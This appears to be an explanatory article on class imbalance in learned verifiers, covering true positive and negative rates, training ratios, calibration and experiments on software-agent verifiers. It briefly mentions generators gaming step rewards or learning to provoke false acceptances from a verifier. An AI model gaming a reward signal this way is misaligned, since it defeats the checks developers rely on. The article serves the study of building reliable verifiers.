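# Class imbalance in learned verifiers: why balanced training data can still give unequal accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions

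## What a learned verifier is and how its two kinds of error are counted

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. The solution may be a worked answer to a mathematics question, a piece of code, or a trajectory, which is the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, actions, tool outputs and final result. The solution usually comes from a language model, called the generator. Developers make a verifier by further training a language model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. They can also ask a general language model for a verdict without this training, in which case it is called a prompted verifier.

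When a problem has an answer key, a short program can check solutions to it. Learned verifiers are for new questions and for fields where reference answers are missing or expensive. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these models and uses "verifier" and "reward model" interchangeably. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which rank solutions by quality, from verifiers, which decide whether each solution is correct. The difference matters because a model can rank solutions nearly correctly and still be wrong about which of them to accept.

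One of the two main uses of verifiers is choosing among sampled solutions. In best-of-k selection, the generator attempts the same problem k times, and the system keeps the attempt that the verifier scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that this helped about as much on grade-school mathematics as making the model 30 times larger. Their results improved up to about 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk that a wrong solution would fool the verifier.

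The other use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator produces solutions, the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Every score affects training, not only the highest one. A verifier can therefore do well at one job and badly at the other. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two software-agent verifiers that were almost equally good at selection but very unequal as sources of reward.

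### Whole solutions and single steps

An outcome verifier judges a complete solution once, while a process verifier judges each step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the outcome verifier answers one Yes/No question about the final answer. The process verifier marks every step correct or incorrect before it gives its Yes or No.

Outcome labels are easy to collect because a program can often produce them, but only step labels show where the reasoning went wrong. Step labels are harder to collect, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a generator can more easily game step rewards if developers specify them badly. Step labels have worked better for selecting solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained on identical solutions with different kinds of label. When each model picked the best of 500 attempts, those trained on step labels did better at every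 training set size. Liu and colleagues consider the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and step scores are noisier.

The boundary between outcome verifiers and step verifiers has also blurred, because some outcome verifiers now write out their reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning can include a check of each step. The training method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards only a correct final verdict but aims to strengthen the step checking in the written reasoning. Errors are counted the same way for all these verifiers, using steps instead of solutions when the verifier judges steps.

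### How developers train a verifier

Developers usually follow the broad procedure that Cobbe and colleagues described in 2021. They start with problems whose solutions a program can check, and run the generator on each problem many times. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem. They trained their generator for only two passes over the data because longer training made its solutions too similar. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) used 16 samples for each of about 7,300 competition mathematics questions. Collecting solutions from software agents takes much more work. Shum and colleagues gathered over 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable.

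Each solution is then labelled correct or incorrect. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the answer key. In software, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the changed code behaves as it should. Both methods can mislabel solutions. A solution can reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure labels such solutions correct. Tests can also fail good code, so Shum and colleagues dropped tasks on which no attempt had passed, suspecting many of them of having unfair tests or vague descriptions. Accuracy figures based on such labels measure agreement with the answer key or the tests, which is close to correctness but not identical to it.

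The developers then decide how many examples of each class to keep. The training ratio is the ratio of correct to incorrect examples. A 1:1 ratio is common. For example, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful trajectories, though they published selection results and not the accuracy on each class.

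In the fine-tuning itself, the model reads the problem and the solution, followed by a question such as whether the assistant resolved the user's request. Training adjusts the model so that its next word is YES for a correct solution and NO for an incorrect one. Write y = 1 for a correct solution, y = 0 for an incorrect one, and r for the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The quantity that training minimises, averaged over all examples, is then the cross-entropy loss:

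loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A confident mistake costs a great deal under this formula and a hesitant one costs little.

To score a new solution, nobody needs to wait for the model to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the score uses just two of them:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60, NO 0.20 and all other words together 0.20, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* instead attaches a small output layer that produces the score directly. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier that writes a critique before its verdict, generates 16 critiques of the same solution, and takes the share that end in "True" as the score.

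### Counting the errors

To turn a score into a verdict, the verifier accepts every solution that scores above a threshold and rejects the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts whenever YES is more likely than NO. The verdict is wrong if the verifier accepts an incorrect solution (a false acceptance) or rejects a correct one (a false rejection).

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 solutions to a set of hard problems and only 100 are correct. The base rate, meaning the share of correct solutions among those the verifier meets, is 10%. An imaginary verifier might give these counts:

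| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Incorrect solutions | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

"Positive" always means a correct solution. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 90/100 = 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects, here 630/900 = 70%. The false rejection rate is 1 − TPR, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − TNR, or 30%. The class gap is TPR − TNR, or 20 percentage points, so the verifier is more accurate on correct solutions than on incorrect ones.

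Counting the two errors separately is useful because they can affect training differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that the kind of error affects training more than the number of errors. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while mistakes that the generator can learn to provoke stall progress or cause collapse. False acceptances are the obvious candidates for the second kind, since each one rewards a wrong solution.

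Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two rates in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

For the verifier in the table, this gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. A verifier that rejects every solution is wrong about the 100 correct ones and right about the 900 incorrect ones, so its accuracy is 90%. When one class is rare, a useless rule can have higher accuracy than an informative one, which statisticians call the accuracy paradox. Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, avoids this by giving both classes equal weight. The verifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of 80%, while the one that rejects everything has 50%, the same as random guessing.

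Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the verifier stricter, so TNR goes up or stays the same while TPR goes down or stays the same. To describe a verifier without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. Shum and colleagues computed the AUC over 16,000 trajectories but called it "accuracy", which readers could mistake for the share of correct verdicts.

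A verifier with a high AUC can still have any gap between its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. If it scores every correct solution 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.6, its AUC is 1, and best-of-k selection finds a correct solution whenever there is one. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts everything, so its TPR is 100% and its TNR is 0%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would bring both rates to 100%, but only someone who had looked at the two rates separately would know to raise it.

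Calibration error (ECE, for "expected calibration error") measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean as probabilities. Researchers sort the solutions into bins by score, ten of them in Shum and colleagues' work, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its solutions that are in fact correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all solutions in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

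If a fifth of all solutions score about 0.9 and only 60% of those are correct, their bin adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the calibration error. This measure matters most in reinforcement learning, where the score is often used directly as the reward. It does not show whether the verifier is less accurate on correct solutions than on incorrect ones. If 10% of solutions are correct, a verifier that gives every solution a score of 0.1 has a calibration error of zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 it rejects every correct solution.

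### Why developers balance the training set

The accuracy paradox affects training as well as measurement. A model that can't yet tell correct solutions from incorrect ones achieves its lowest cross-entropy loss by giving every solution the same score, equal to the share of correct examples in the training set. With a 1:3 ratio of correct to incorrect examples, that score is 0.25, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects everything. Further training may or may not correct this.

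Yang and colleagues trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched the label, on data in which about 75% of the solutions were incorrect. The verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" to everything, which earns the reward about three times out of four. The problem went away when they sampled correct and incorrect solutions at 1:1. With that ratio, always giving the same answer earns the reward only half the time.

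Process verifiers often have the opposite imbalance, because most steps are correct even in solutions that fail. The step labels for *TIM-PRM* (2025) were mostly "Correct", which risked producing a verifier that approves every step. *TIM-PRM* left the numbers unequal and gave examples containing an incorrect step more weight in the loss. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to a small classifier that detects faulty steps. Errors made up 26% of its training steps and each counted three times, which gave the two classes nearly equal total weight (78 for errors and 74 for correct steps).

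*CoVerRL* (2026) defends equal numbers on more theoretical grounds, arguing that balanced sampling is an implicit form of preference training, in which a model learns to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. If so, that is a reason to expect the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. However, preference training constrains only the difference between the two scores, so they can both fall above the threshold, both fall below it, or fall on opposite sides.

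Balanced training data stops a verifier from scoring well in training by always giving the more common answer, but it may not make the verifier equally good at recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Overall accuracy is not enough to check this. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% is right 80% of the time, as is a verifier with 80% on each. For their balanced run, Yang and colleagues plotted only accuracy and the F1 score (which combines TPR with the share of accepted solutions that are correct), not the accuracy on each class.

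## Theory: why equal numbers do not give equal accuracy

A perfectly trained verifier with unlimited data can be much better at recognising correct solutions than incorrect ones, even if its training set held equal numbers of both. With equal numbers, the goal of training is to maximise the average of the two accuracies, and that average is often highest when the two accuracies are unequal.

### What training on equal numbers aims for

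Let x be everything a verifier can detect about a solution. Let p₁(x) be how common x is among correct solutions, and p₀(x) how common it is among incorrect ones.

As with a verifier that cannot tell any solutions apart, the cross-entropy loss for solutions with the same evidence x is lowest when their score equals the share of them that is correct. With a 1:1 training ratio, the ideal score is therefore:

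score(x) = p₁(x) / (p₁(x) + p₀(x))

This is above 0.5 exactly when p₁(x) is larger than p₀(x), so at a threshold of 0.5 the ideal verifier accepts a solution when the evidence is more likely among correct solutions than among incorrect ones.

This rule gives the highest possible balanced accuracy. Let A be the set of all evidence that leads to acceptance. The TPR is the sum of p₁(x) over A, and the TNR is 1 minus the sum of p₀(x) over A, so:

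balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = 1/2 + 1/2 × [sum over A of (p₁(x) − p₀(x))]

Each x in A adds to the sum if p₁(x) is above p₀(x) and subtracts from it if p₁(x) is below p₀(x). The best A therefore contains every x that adds and none that subtracts, and a threshold of 0.5 selects this set. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, give the general rule that ordinary accuracy is highest when the classifier accepts at a probability of correctness above 0.5, and balanced accuracy is highest when it accepts above the base rate. With equal classes the two thresholds are the same. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, proved that simple methods, including training with a loss that balances the two classes, reach the best balanced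 accuracy as the data grow.

The derivation does not require TPR to equal TNR, because only their mean matters. The two rates are equal if the evidence for one class mirrors the evidence for the other, as with two bell curves of the same width, but there is no general reason to expect this symmetry between correct and incorrect solutions.

Another way to see this is to ask what equal numbers do guarantee. On a balanced set, the ideal verifier's average score is 0.5, because its scores are true probabilities and half of the solutions are correct. The class gap depends on something else, the share of solutions that the verifier accepts:

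class gap = TPR − TNR = 2 × (share accepted) − 1

The gap is zero only if exactly half of the scores are above 0.5. An average of 0.5 does not ensure this. If a third of the solutions are so bad that they score almost 0, the others must average about 0.75, and the verifier will probably accept most of the others.

### Obvious and plausible errors

A worked example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose x is a single number, higher for solutions that look more correct. Among correct solutions, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Of the incorrect solutions, 70% contain obvious errors, such as code that does not run, and their mean is −3. The other 30% contain plausible errors, and their mean is 0.5, half a standard deviation below the mean for correct solutions. Both groups of incorrect solutions have standard deviation 1.

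The ideal verifier's score passes 0.5 where the curves for the two classes cross. With φ for the standard bell curve, that is where:

φ(x − 1) = 0.7 φ(x + 3) + 0.3 φ(x − 0.5)

The cutoff is x ≈ −0.82. About 97% of correct solutions lie above it, which gives the TPR. The verifier rejects 98.5% of obvious errors but only 9.3% of plausible ones, so the TNR is 0.7 × 98.5% + 0.3 × 9.3%, or about 72%. The class gap is 25 percentage points.

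A cutoff of about 0.13 would make the verifier equally accurate on both classes, at 81% each, but balanced accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%. This higher cutoff would catch more plausible errors but also reject more correct solutions. Because a balanced set has ten correct solutions for every three plausible errors, balanced accuracy is higher when the verifier accepts most plausible errors.

Suppose the generator improves and stops making most of its obvious errors, so that plausible ones become 80% of the incorrect class. (Experiments with generators of different strength, covered later, test whether this happens.) The verifier still rejects 98.5% of obvious errors and 9.3% of plausible ones, but its TNR falls to 0.2 × 98.5% + 0.8 × 9.3%, or about 27%. Retraining on the new solutions, again at 1:1, raises the cutoff to about 0.31.

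| Plausible errors among incorrect solutions | Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Trained at 1:1 on this mix | 97% | 72% | 84% |
| 80% | The same verifier | 97% | 27% | 62% |
| 80% | Retrained at 1:1 on the new mix | 76% | 54% | 65% |

Retraining doubles the TNR but lowers the TPR by 21 points, so balanced accuracy rises by only 3 points. More data would not help, because the evidence overlaps too much between correct solutions and plausible errors. Even on an equal mix of only these two groups, a verifier could do no better than 60% on each. Improving on that would require better evidence, for instance from running the code.

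AUC would not reveal most of this. It falls from 0.89 to 0.71 when the mix changes, correctly reflecting that the task has become harder. But it is 0.71 both before and after retraining, because both verifiers rank solutions by the same x.

### What a new base rate changes

A verifier's TPR and TNR each describe one class, so they stay the same if the base rate changes and nothing else does. The meaning of its scores changes, however. If b is the share of correct solutions in training and b′ the share in use, then:

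new odds of correctness = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved this for two classes, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a version for any number of classes. The result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a solution is correct are p₁(x)/p₀(x) times the prior odds, and only the prior odds change when the class balance changes.

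A verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions might give a solution a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1 that it is correct. If only 10% of the generator's solutions are correct, the odds become 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the real probability of correctness is 25%. A solution then needs a score above 0.9 to be more likely correct than incorrect.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. On test sets where one class made up only 10%, correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also gave a procedure for when the new base rate is unknown. It corrects the scores using a first guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. This procedure estimated the 10% share at 14.7% and still reached 93.6% accuracy.

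The correction improves overall accuracy but can make the class gap much worse. In the example with 30% plausible errors, a base rate of 10% moves the best cutoff to about 2.7. The verifier then rejects 99.6% of incorrect solutions but accepts only 4% of correct ones. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 90%, about the same as rejecting every solution.

The formula also assumes that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. Elkan states this assumption explicitly, and the change from 30% to 80% plausible errors breaks it. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that base-rate corrections may fail when the evidence within a class changes, and proposes treating each class as a set of subclasses whose shares can shift. This problem is hard to avoid for verifiers because a stronger generator produces more correct solutions, which changes the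 base rate, and its remaining errors are probably different too.

### What a new training ratio changes

Developers often respond to a class gap by changing the training ratio. In theory the effect is simple. If the training set has n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect examples, the ideal verifier's score, expressed as log-odds, is:

log-odds = log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] + log(n₁/n₀)

The second term is the same for every solution. Changing the ratio therefore adds a constant to all the scores and leaves their order as it was, so the AUC and best-of-k selection are unaffected. With the threshold still at 0.5, more correct examples raise the TPR and lower the TNR, and more incorrect examples do the opposite. The example with 30% plausible errors gives:

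| Training ratio | Cutoff on x | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | −1.28 | 99% | 68% | 83.5% |
| 1:1 | −0.82 | 97% | 72% | 84.2% |
| 1:2.4 | 0.13 | 81% | 81% | 80.7% |
| 1:3 | 0.55 | 67% | 86% | 76.5% |

For an ideal verifier, changing the ratio of correct to incorrect training examples has the same effect as keeping it at 1:1 and moving the threshold. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also notes this equivalence. Elkan shows that multiplying the number of incorrect examples by t/(1 − t) makes a threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of t. For example, tripling them has the effect of a threshold of 0.75.

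Saerens and colleagues mention a "min-max" rule for people who do not know the base rate, which is to prepare for the least favourable one. In this example that is about 29%, or 1:2.4, the ratio at which accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions is equal. A verifier trained at that ratio is right 81% of the time whatever the base rate turns out to be, while the accuracy of the 1:1 verifier ranges from 72% to 97%. Equal accuracy is therefore a sensible goal for someone who wants protection against the worst case, but training on equal numbers serves a different goal.

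No single ratio always equalises TPR and TNR. When plausible errors make up 80% of the incorrect class, the equalising ratio is about 1:1.2. A verifier retrained on that mix of errors at 1:2.4 would have a TPR of 15% and a TNR of 95%.

Elkan doubted that rebalancing was worthwhile. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class sizes changes only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees grow in much the same way at any class ratio, although pruning can then reduce a tree to one that always predicts the more common class. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and choosing the threshold afterwards. This analysis does not cover fine-tuned language models, for which changing the ratio can change which evidence the model uses and how it ranks solutions. The experiments in the next section measure how much this matters.

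How developers reach a ratio matters too. Elkan's theorem holds only if adding or deleting examples leaves the mix within each class unchanged. A developer who reaches 1:1 by discarding incorrect solutions that are too short, or by keeping only those from hard problems, also changes the share of plausible errors.

### One class may be more varied

The classes can differ in ways other than their share of plausible errors, and the best-studied of these is how varied each class is. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) considered two equally common classes with normally distributed evidence, one more spread out than the other. They proved that the most accurate linear classifier always makes more errors on the more spread-out class.

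In a one-dimensional example, a verifier's scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct solutions, and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. With a cutoff halfway between the means, the TPR is 84% and the TNR is 69%, because the incorrect solutions' scores are more spread out and a larger share of them cross the cutoff. The cutoff that maximizes balanced accuracy is lower, at −0.24, and gives a TPR of 89% and a TNR of 65%. It improves balanced accuracy by only 0.4 points but widens the gap between TPR and TNR from 15 to 24 points.

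*Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives exact error rates for linear classifiers when the number of features and the number of examples are both very large. A class's error depends on its spread along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. Spread in other directions does not directly increase the error. In one simulation, increasing one class's spread raised its error steeply and raised the other class's error less. In another simulation, the conditions that gave both classes their lowest error did not give the smallest gap between their errors.

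Kaushik and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 11 pretrained image-recognition networks, using ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories of roughly equal size. The networks tended to be less accurate on categories with more spread, with an average correlation of about −0.7 between accuracy and measures of spread. The researchers describe spread as one of possibly several causes, and point out that their theory covers only linear models. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap in one standard network, which recognises its best ImageNet category 100% of the time and its worst 16% of the time.

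Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on a classifier's total error, and more varied classes contribute more to that bound. This supports the same explanation, but less strongly than an exact result would, because the error can be low even when the bound is high. They also point out that several well-known loss functions for unequal class sizes become ordinary cross-entropy when the sizes are equal, so these corrections have no effect at a 1:1 ratio.

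The choice of model seems to matter less than the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) compared image classifiers of different designs and found that they had trouble with the same categories. The paper conjectures that classifiers do badly on a category when another category has very similar features, as with cats and dogs. For a verifier, the equivalent would be incorrect solutions that look like correct ones.

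Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, can widen the accuracy gap between classes. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' two-class model, it moves the boundary further towards the harder class. In their experiment on a balanced set of small photographs, it raised the error on cats from 11.3% to 34.8% and the error on cars from 1.8% to 6.1%. Hardening a verifier against attempts to fool it might have a similar effect, though a language model is very different from the two-class model.

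Incorrect solutions may be the more varied class, since a solution can go wrong at any step and in many ways, but for verifiers this is a conjecture. The opposite is also possible, because a problem can have many valid solutions and a weak generator may repeat the same few mistakes.

### One class may have noisier labels

Labels can be less reliable for one class than for the other. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for programming problems with public tests, the limited checks that come with each problem. A program that fails one of these tests is wrong by definition, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model. If a developer used these tests to label a training set, the "incorrect" half would be labeled accurately, but many programs in the "correct"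 half would be wrong.

Perhaps surprisingly, this does not have to create a gap. Suppose that a share e of the examples labelled correct are really incorrect solutions, picked at random. With equal numbers under each label, the ideal verifier accepts when:

(1 − e) p₁(x) + e p₀(x) > p₀(x)

Subtracting e p₀(x) from both sides and dividing by 1 − e leaves p₁(x) > p₀(x), the same rule as before. The scores are less extreme, but the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 do not change.

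Real mislabelling is unlikely to be random, because plausible errors are the most likely to pass a test. In the example with 80% plausible errors, suppose that a fifth of the solutions labelled correct are also plausible errors. The ideal verifier's TPR then rises from 76% to about 79%, and its TNR falls from 54% to about 50%. It becomes more lenient because some plausible errors were labelled correct in its training data. Tests that fail good code would make it stricter.

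Noisy labels also distort the measured gap. If a fifth of the test solutions labelled correct are actually wrong, a perfect verifier will reject them and appear to have a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 100%, a gap of −20 points caused entirely by the labels.

### One class may have a telltale cue

Some features appear in only one class. For example, 60% of incorrect solutions might end in an error message, while no correct solution does. If the verifier can detect nothing else, it should reject every solution with the message and accept the rest, because with balanced classes the rest include 100 correct solutions for every 40 incorrect ones. The TPR is then 100% and the TNR is 60%. If the feature instead appears only in correct solutions, and in 60% of them, such as a closing line that follows a successful check, the TPR is 60% and the TNR is 100%.

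The cue can be the problem itself. In a typical collection, most correct solutions come from easy problems and most incorrect ones come from hard problems. A training set with a 1:1 ratio of correct to incorrect solutions overall can have a 9:1 ratio on easy problems and a 1:9 ratio on hard ones. A verifier that ignored the solution and simply accepted everything on easy problems and rejected everything on hard ones would then be 90% accurate on both classes, with a class gap of zero on the whole set. On the hard problems alone, it would have a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%.

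This simple arithmetic shows how a verifier could best use such a cue. Finding out whether a given verifier relies on one requires experiments that remove the cue or balance the classes within each problem.

### Limited data and limited models

Everything so far concerns ideal verifiers. Real ones learn from limited data and may not reach the lowest possible loss, and Saerens and colleagues note that a network's outputs approximate true probabilities only if training reaches that minimum. A rare kind of error may not appear often enough for the verifier to learn it. An error that makes up 2% of unsuccessful trajectories would appear about 26 times in a set of 1,318, the number that Pan and colleagues used. The verifier may learn to catch common errors and miss this one, which lowers the TNR. Rare kinds of correct solution can lower the TPR in the same way.

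A model can also behave as if its training data had a different class balance. *Prior2Posterior* (2024), a paper on image classification with very unequal classes, argues that the class frequencies a limited model effectively learns can differ from those in its training data. It estimates the learned frequencies from the model's predictions. If the same happens to verifiers, one trained at 1:1 could act like one trained at 2:1. For example, a verifier that has partly memorised its training set might average 0.5 on those solutions and something quite different on new ones. Theory does not predict which class would benefit in any given verifier.

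### The base model may already lean towards YES

A verifier starts as a general language model, which may already be biased toward judging solutions correct. In the simplest case, this bias adds a constant to every log-odds score, just as changing the ratio of correct to incorrect training solutions would. A bias of 1.1 is equivalent to training on three correct solutions for every incorrect one.

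There is good evidence of such a lean in models without verifier training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. The less reliable the checking was overall, the larger the share of its errors that were false acceptances. Similarly, when Xu, He and colleagues asked two models to look for errors in their own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the models flagged only 9–13% of the incorrect solutions, although about 96–97% of the solutions they flagged were incorrect.

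A general tendency to answer "yes" probably does not explain why verifiers lean towards acceptance. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on short classification tasks on legal texts, phrased either as a choice between two named options or as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no form increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. The lean towards acceptance may therefore have more to do with models judging their own work, or with how hard it is to find an error, than with the form of the answer.

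It is also unclear how much of the lean towards approval remains after training. Fine-tuning at 1:1 penalises a constant lean because it makes the average score too high, and even a modest training set should correct that. A lean that appears only on difficult solutions is harder to remove, because the verifier can correct its average by lowering its scores on obvious errors while still approving plausible ones. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the same model's TPR and TNR on difficult solutions before and after training.

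### The gap can run the other way

In theory, correct solutions can also be the harder class. In a reversed version of the main example, incorrect solutions have mean −1, while 70% of correct solutions are conventional, with mean 3, and 30% are unusual, with mean −0.5. The best cutoff is now 0.82, which gives a TPR of 72% and a TNR of 97%. The verifier accepts only 9% of the unusual correct solutions. If 80% of a new generator's correct solutions were unusual, the same verifier's TPR would fall to 27%.

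Such a verifier has learned what correct solutions usually look like. This can happen when the correct half of the training set is narrow, for example because one generator produced all of it. A correct proof by an unfamiliar method, or a correct repair in an unexpected part of a program, may then look more like the incorrect training examples than the correct ones.

Which class a verifier judges less accurately can depend on the generator. The verifier may accept too many plausible errors from a strong generator that writes in a familiar style, and reject too many correct solutions from a generator that works differently. TPR and TNR therefore describe a verifier's performance on a particular set of solutions, and a developer who changes the generator needs to measure both again.

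## Experiments that change the make-up of the training set

For an ideal verifier, changing the ratio of correct to incorrect training examples only shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. How well it can tell the classes apart depends on the kinds of solution within each. Experiments with fine-tuned language models mostly fit this, since changing the ratio affects calibration a lot and ranking only a little. Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning are the exception, because an unequal ratio can make them fail completely.

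### What random sampling puts into a balanced set

In 2024, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 programming tasks from 11 Python projects, and built an early balanced training set for software agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of the set's 1,318 successful trajectories, and the researchers' own fine-tuned agent, whose work the verifier would later judge, produced the other 875. For each group, the researchers randomly picked the same number of failures.

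Random picking keeps the different kinds of failure in their natural proportions, and many failures are easy to recognise. Pan and colleagues published the lengths of the trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, counted in messages:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trajectories | 5,557 | 491 |
| Shortest | 7 | 13 |
| 25th percentile | 9 | 25 |
| Median | 29 | 33 |
| 90th percentile | 100 | 65 |

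At least a quarter of the failures ended within 9 messages, while no success took fewer than 13, so a rule that rejects everything shorter than 13 messages would catch those failures without rejecting any successes. The training set left out trajectories longer than about 32,000 tokens, which removed between 10% and 25% of the failures. Few of these were very short, so the share of very short failures rose to about 28% or more. This suggests that a verifier could reject about 120 of the 443 failures from GPT-4o and Claude on length alone. The failures also vary more in length than the successes, which is some evidence that incorrect solutions are the more varied class.

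These lengths do not cover the researchers' own agent, which also had obvious failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, it resolved 20.6% and left the code unchanged in 13.8% of its attempts. An attempt that changes nothing cannot succeed, so these attempts made up at least one in six of its failures.

The project a task comes from may be another cue. The pandas library supplied nearly a third of all SWE-Gym tasks but only 14% of the 491 successes, while moto, a smaller project, supplied 32% of the successes. Failures drawn at random would probably include a larger share of pandas tasks than the successes, so a verifier could gain some accuracy by giving lower scores to any solution to a pandas task.

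Pan and colleagues also trained verifiers on different sets of trajectories and had each verifier choose the best of 8 attempts by their agent. With training only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, the resolution rate levelled off at about 22%, barely above the 20.6% for a single attempt. Training only on the agent's own trajectories did somewhat better, and training on a mixture of both did best, at about 27%. A perfect verifier would have reached 37.8%. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since a balanced set from GPT-4o and Claude alone could hold at most 886 trajectories, a third of the mixed set. The selection results do not show whether mixing helped the verifier recognise successes, failures or both.

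The same verifier did badly on stronger agents. Shum and colleagues tested it on two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolve 51.6% and 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Its AUC was respectable, at 0.776 for Flash and 0.752 for Max. But when it selected one of 32 attempts, the models resolved 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly less than with a single attempt.

The two results are compatible because this AUC compares attempts at different tasks as well as attempts at the same one. A verifier that could only tell hard tasks from easy ones would rank many pairs correctly but would not help choose among 32 attempts at one task. Trajectory length may be another reason, because the verifier could process only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues gave their own verifier that limit, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories.

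### Changing the ratio at a fixed size

Shum and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the ratio of successful to failed training trajectories affects a verifier. Keeping the total number of trajectories fixed, they varied the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8, but could not go above 2:1 because successful trajectories were scarce. They tested each verifier on 32 attempts by each agent at each of the 500 tasks.

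| Training ratio | Flash: AUC | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.734 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.736 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.742 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.738 | 70.6% |

Ranking barely depends on the ratio. The highest and lowest AUC differ by 0.027 for Flash and 0.021 for Max, and the selection results differ by 9 and 12 tasks out of 500, respectively. The balanced set has no advantage on either measure, and for Max it has the lowest AUC of the five sets. The researchers don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

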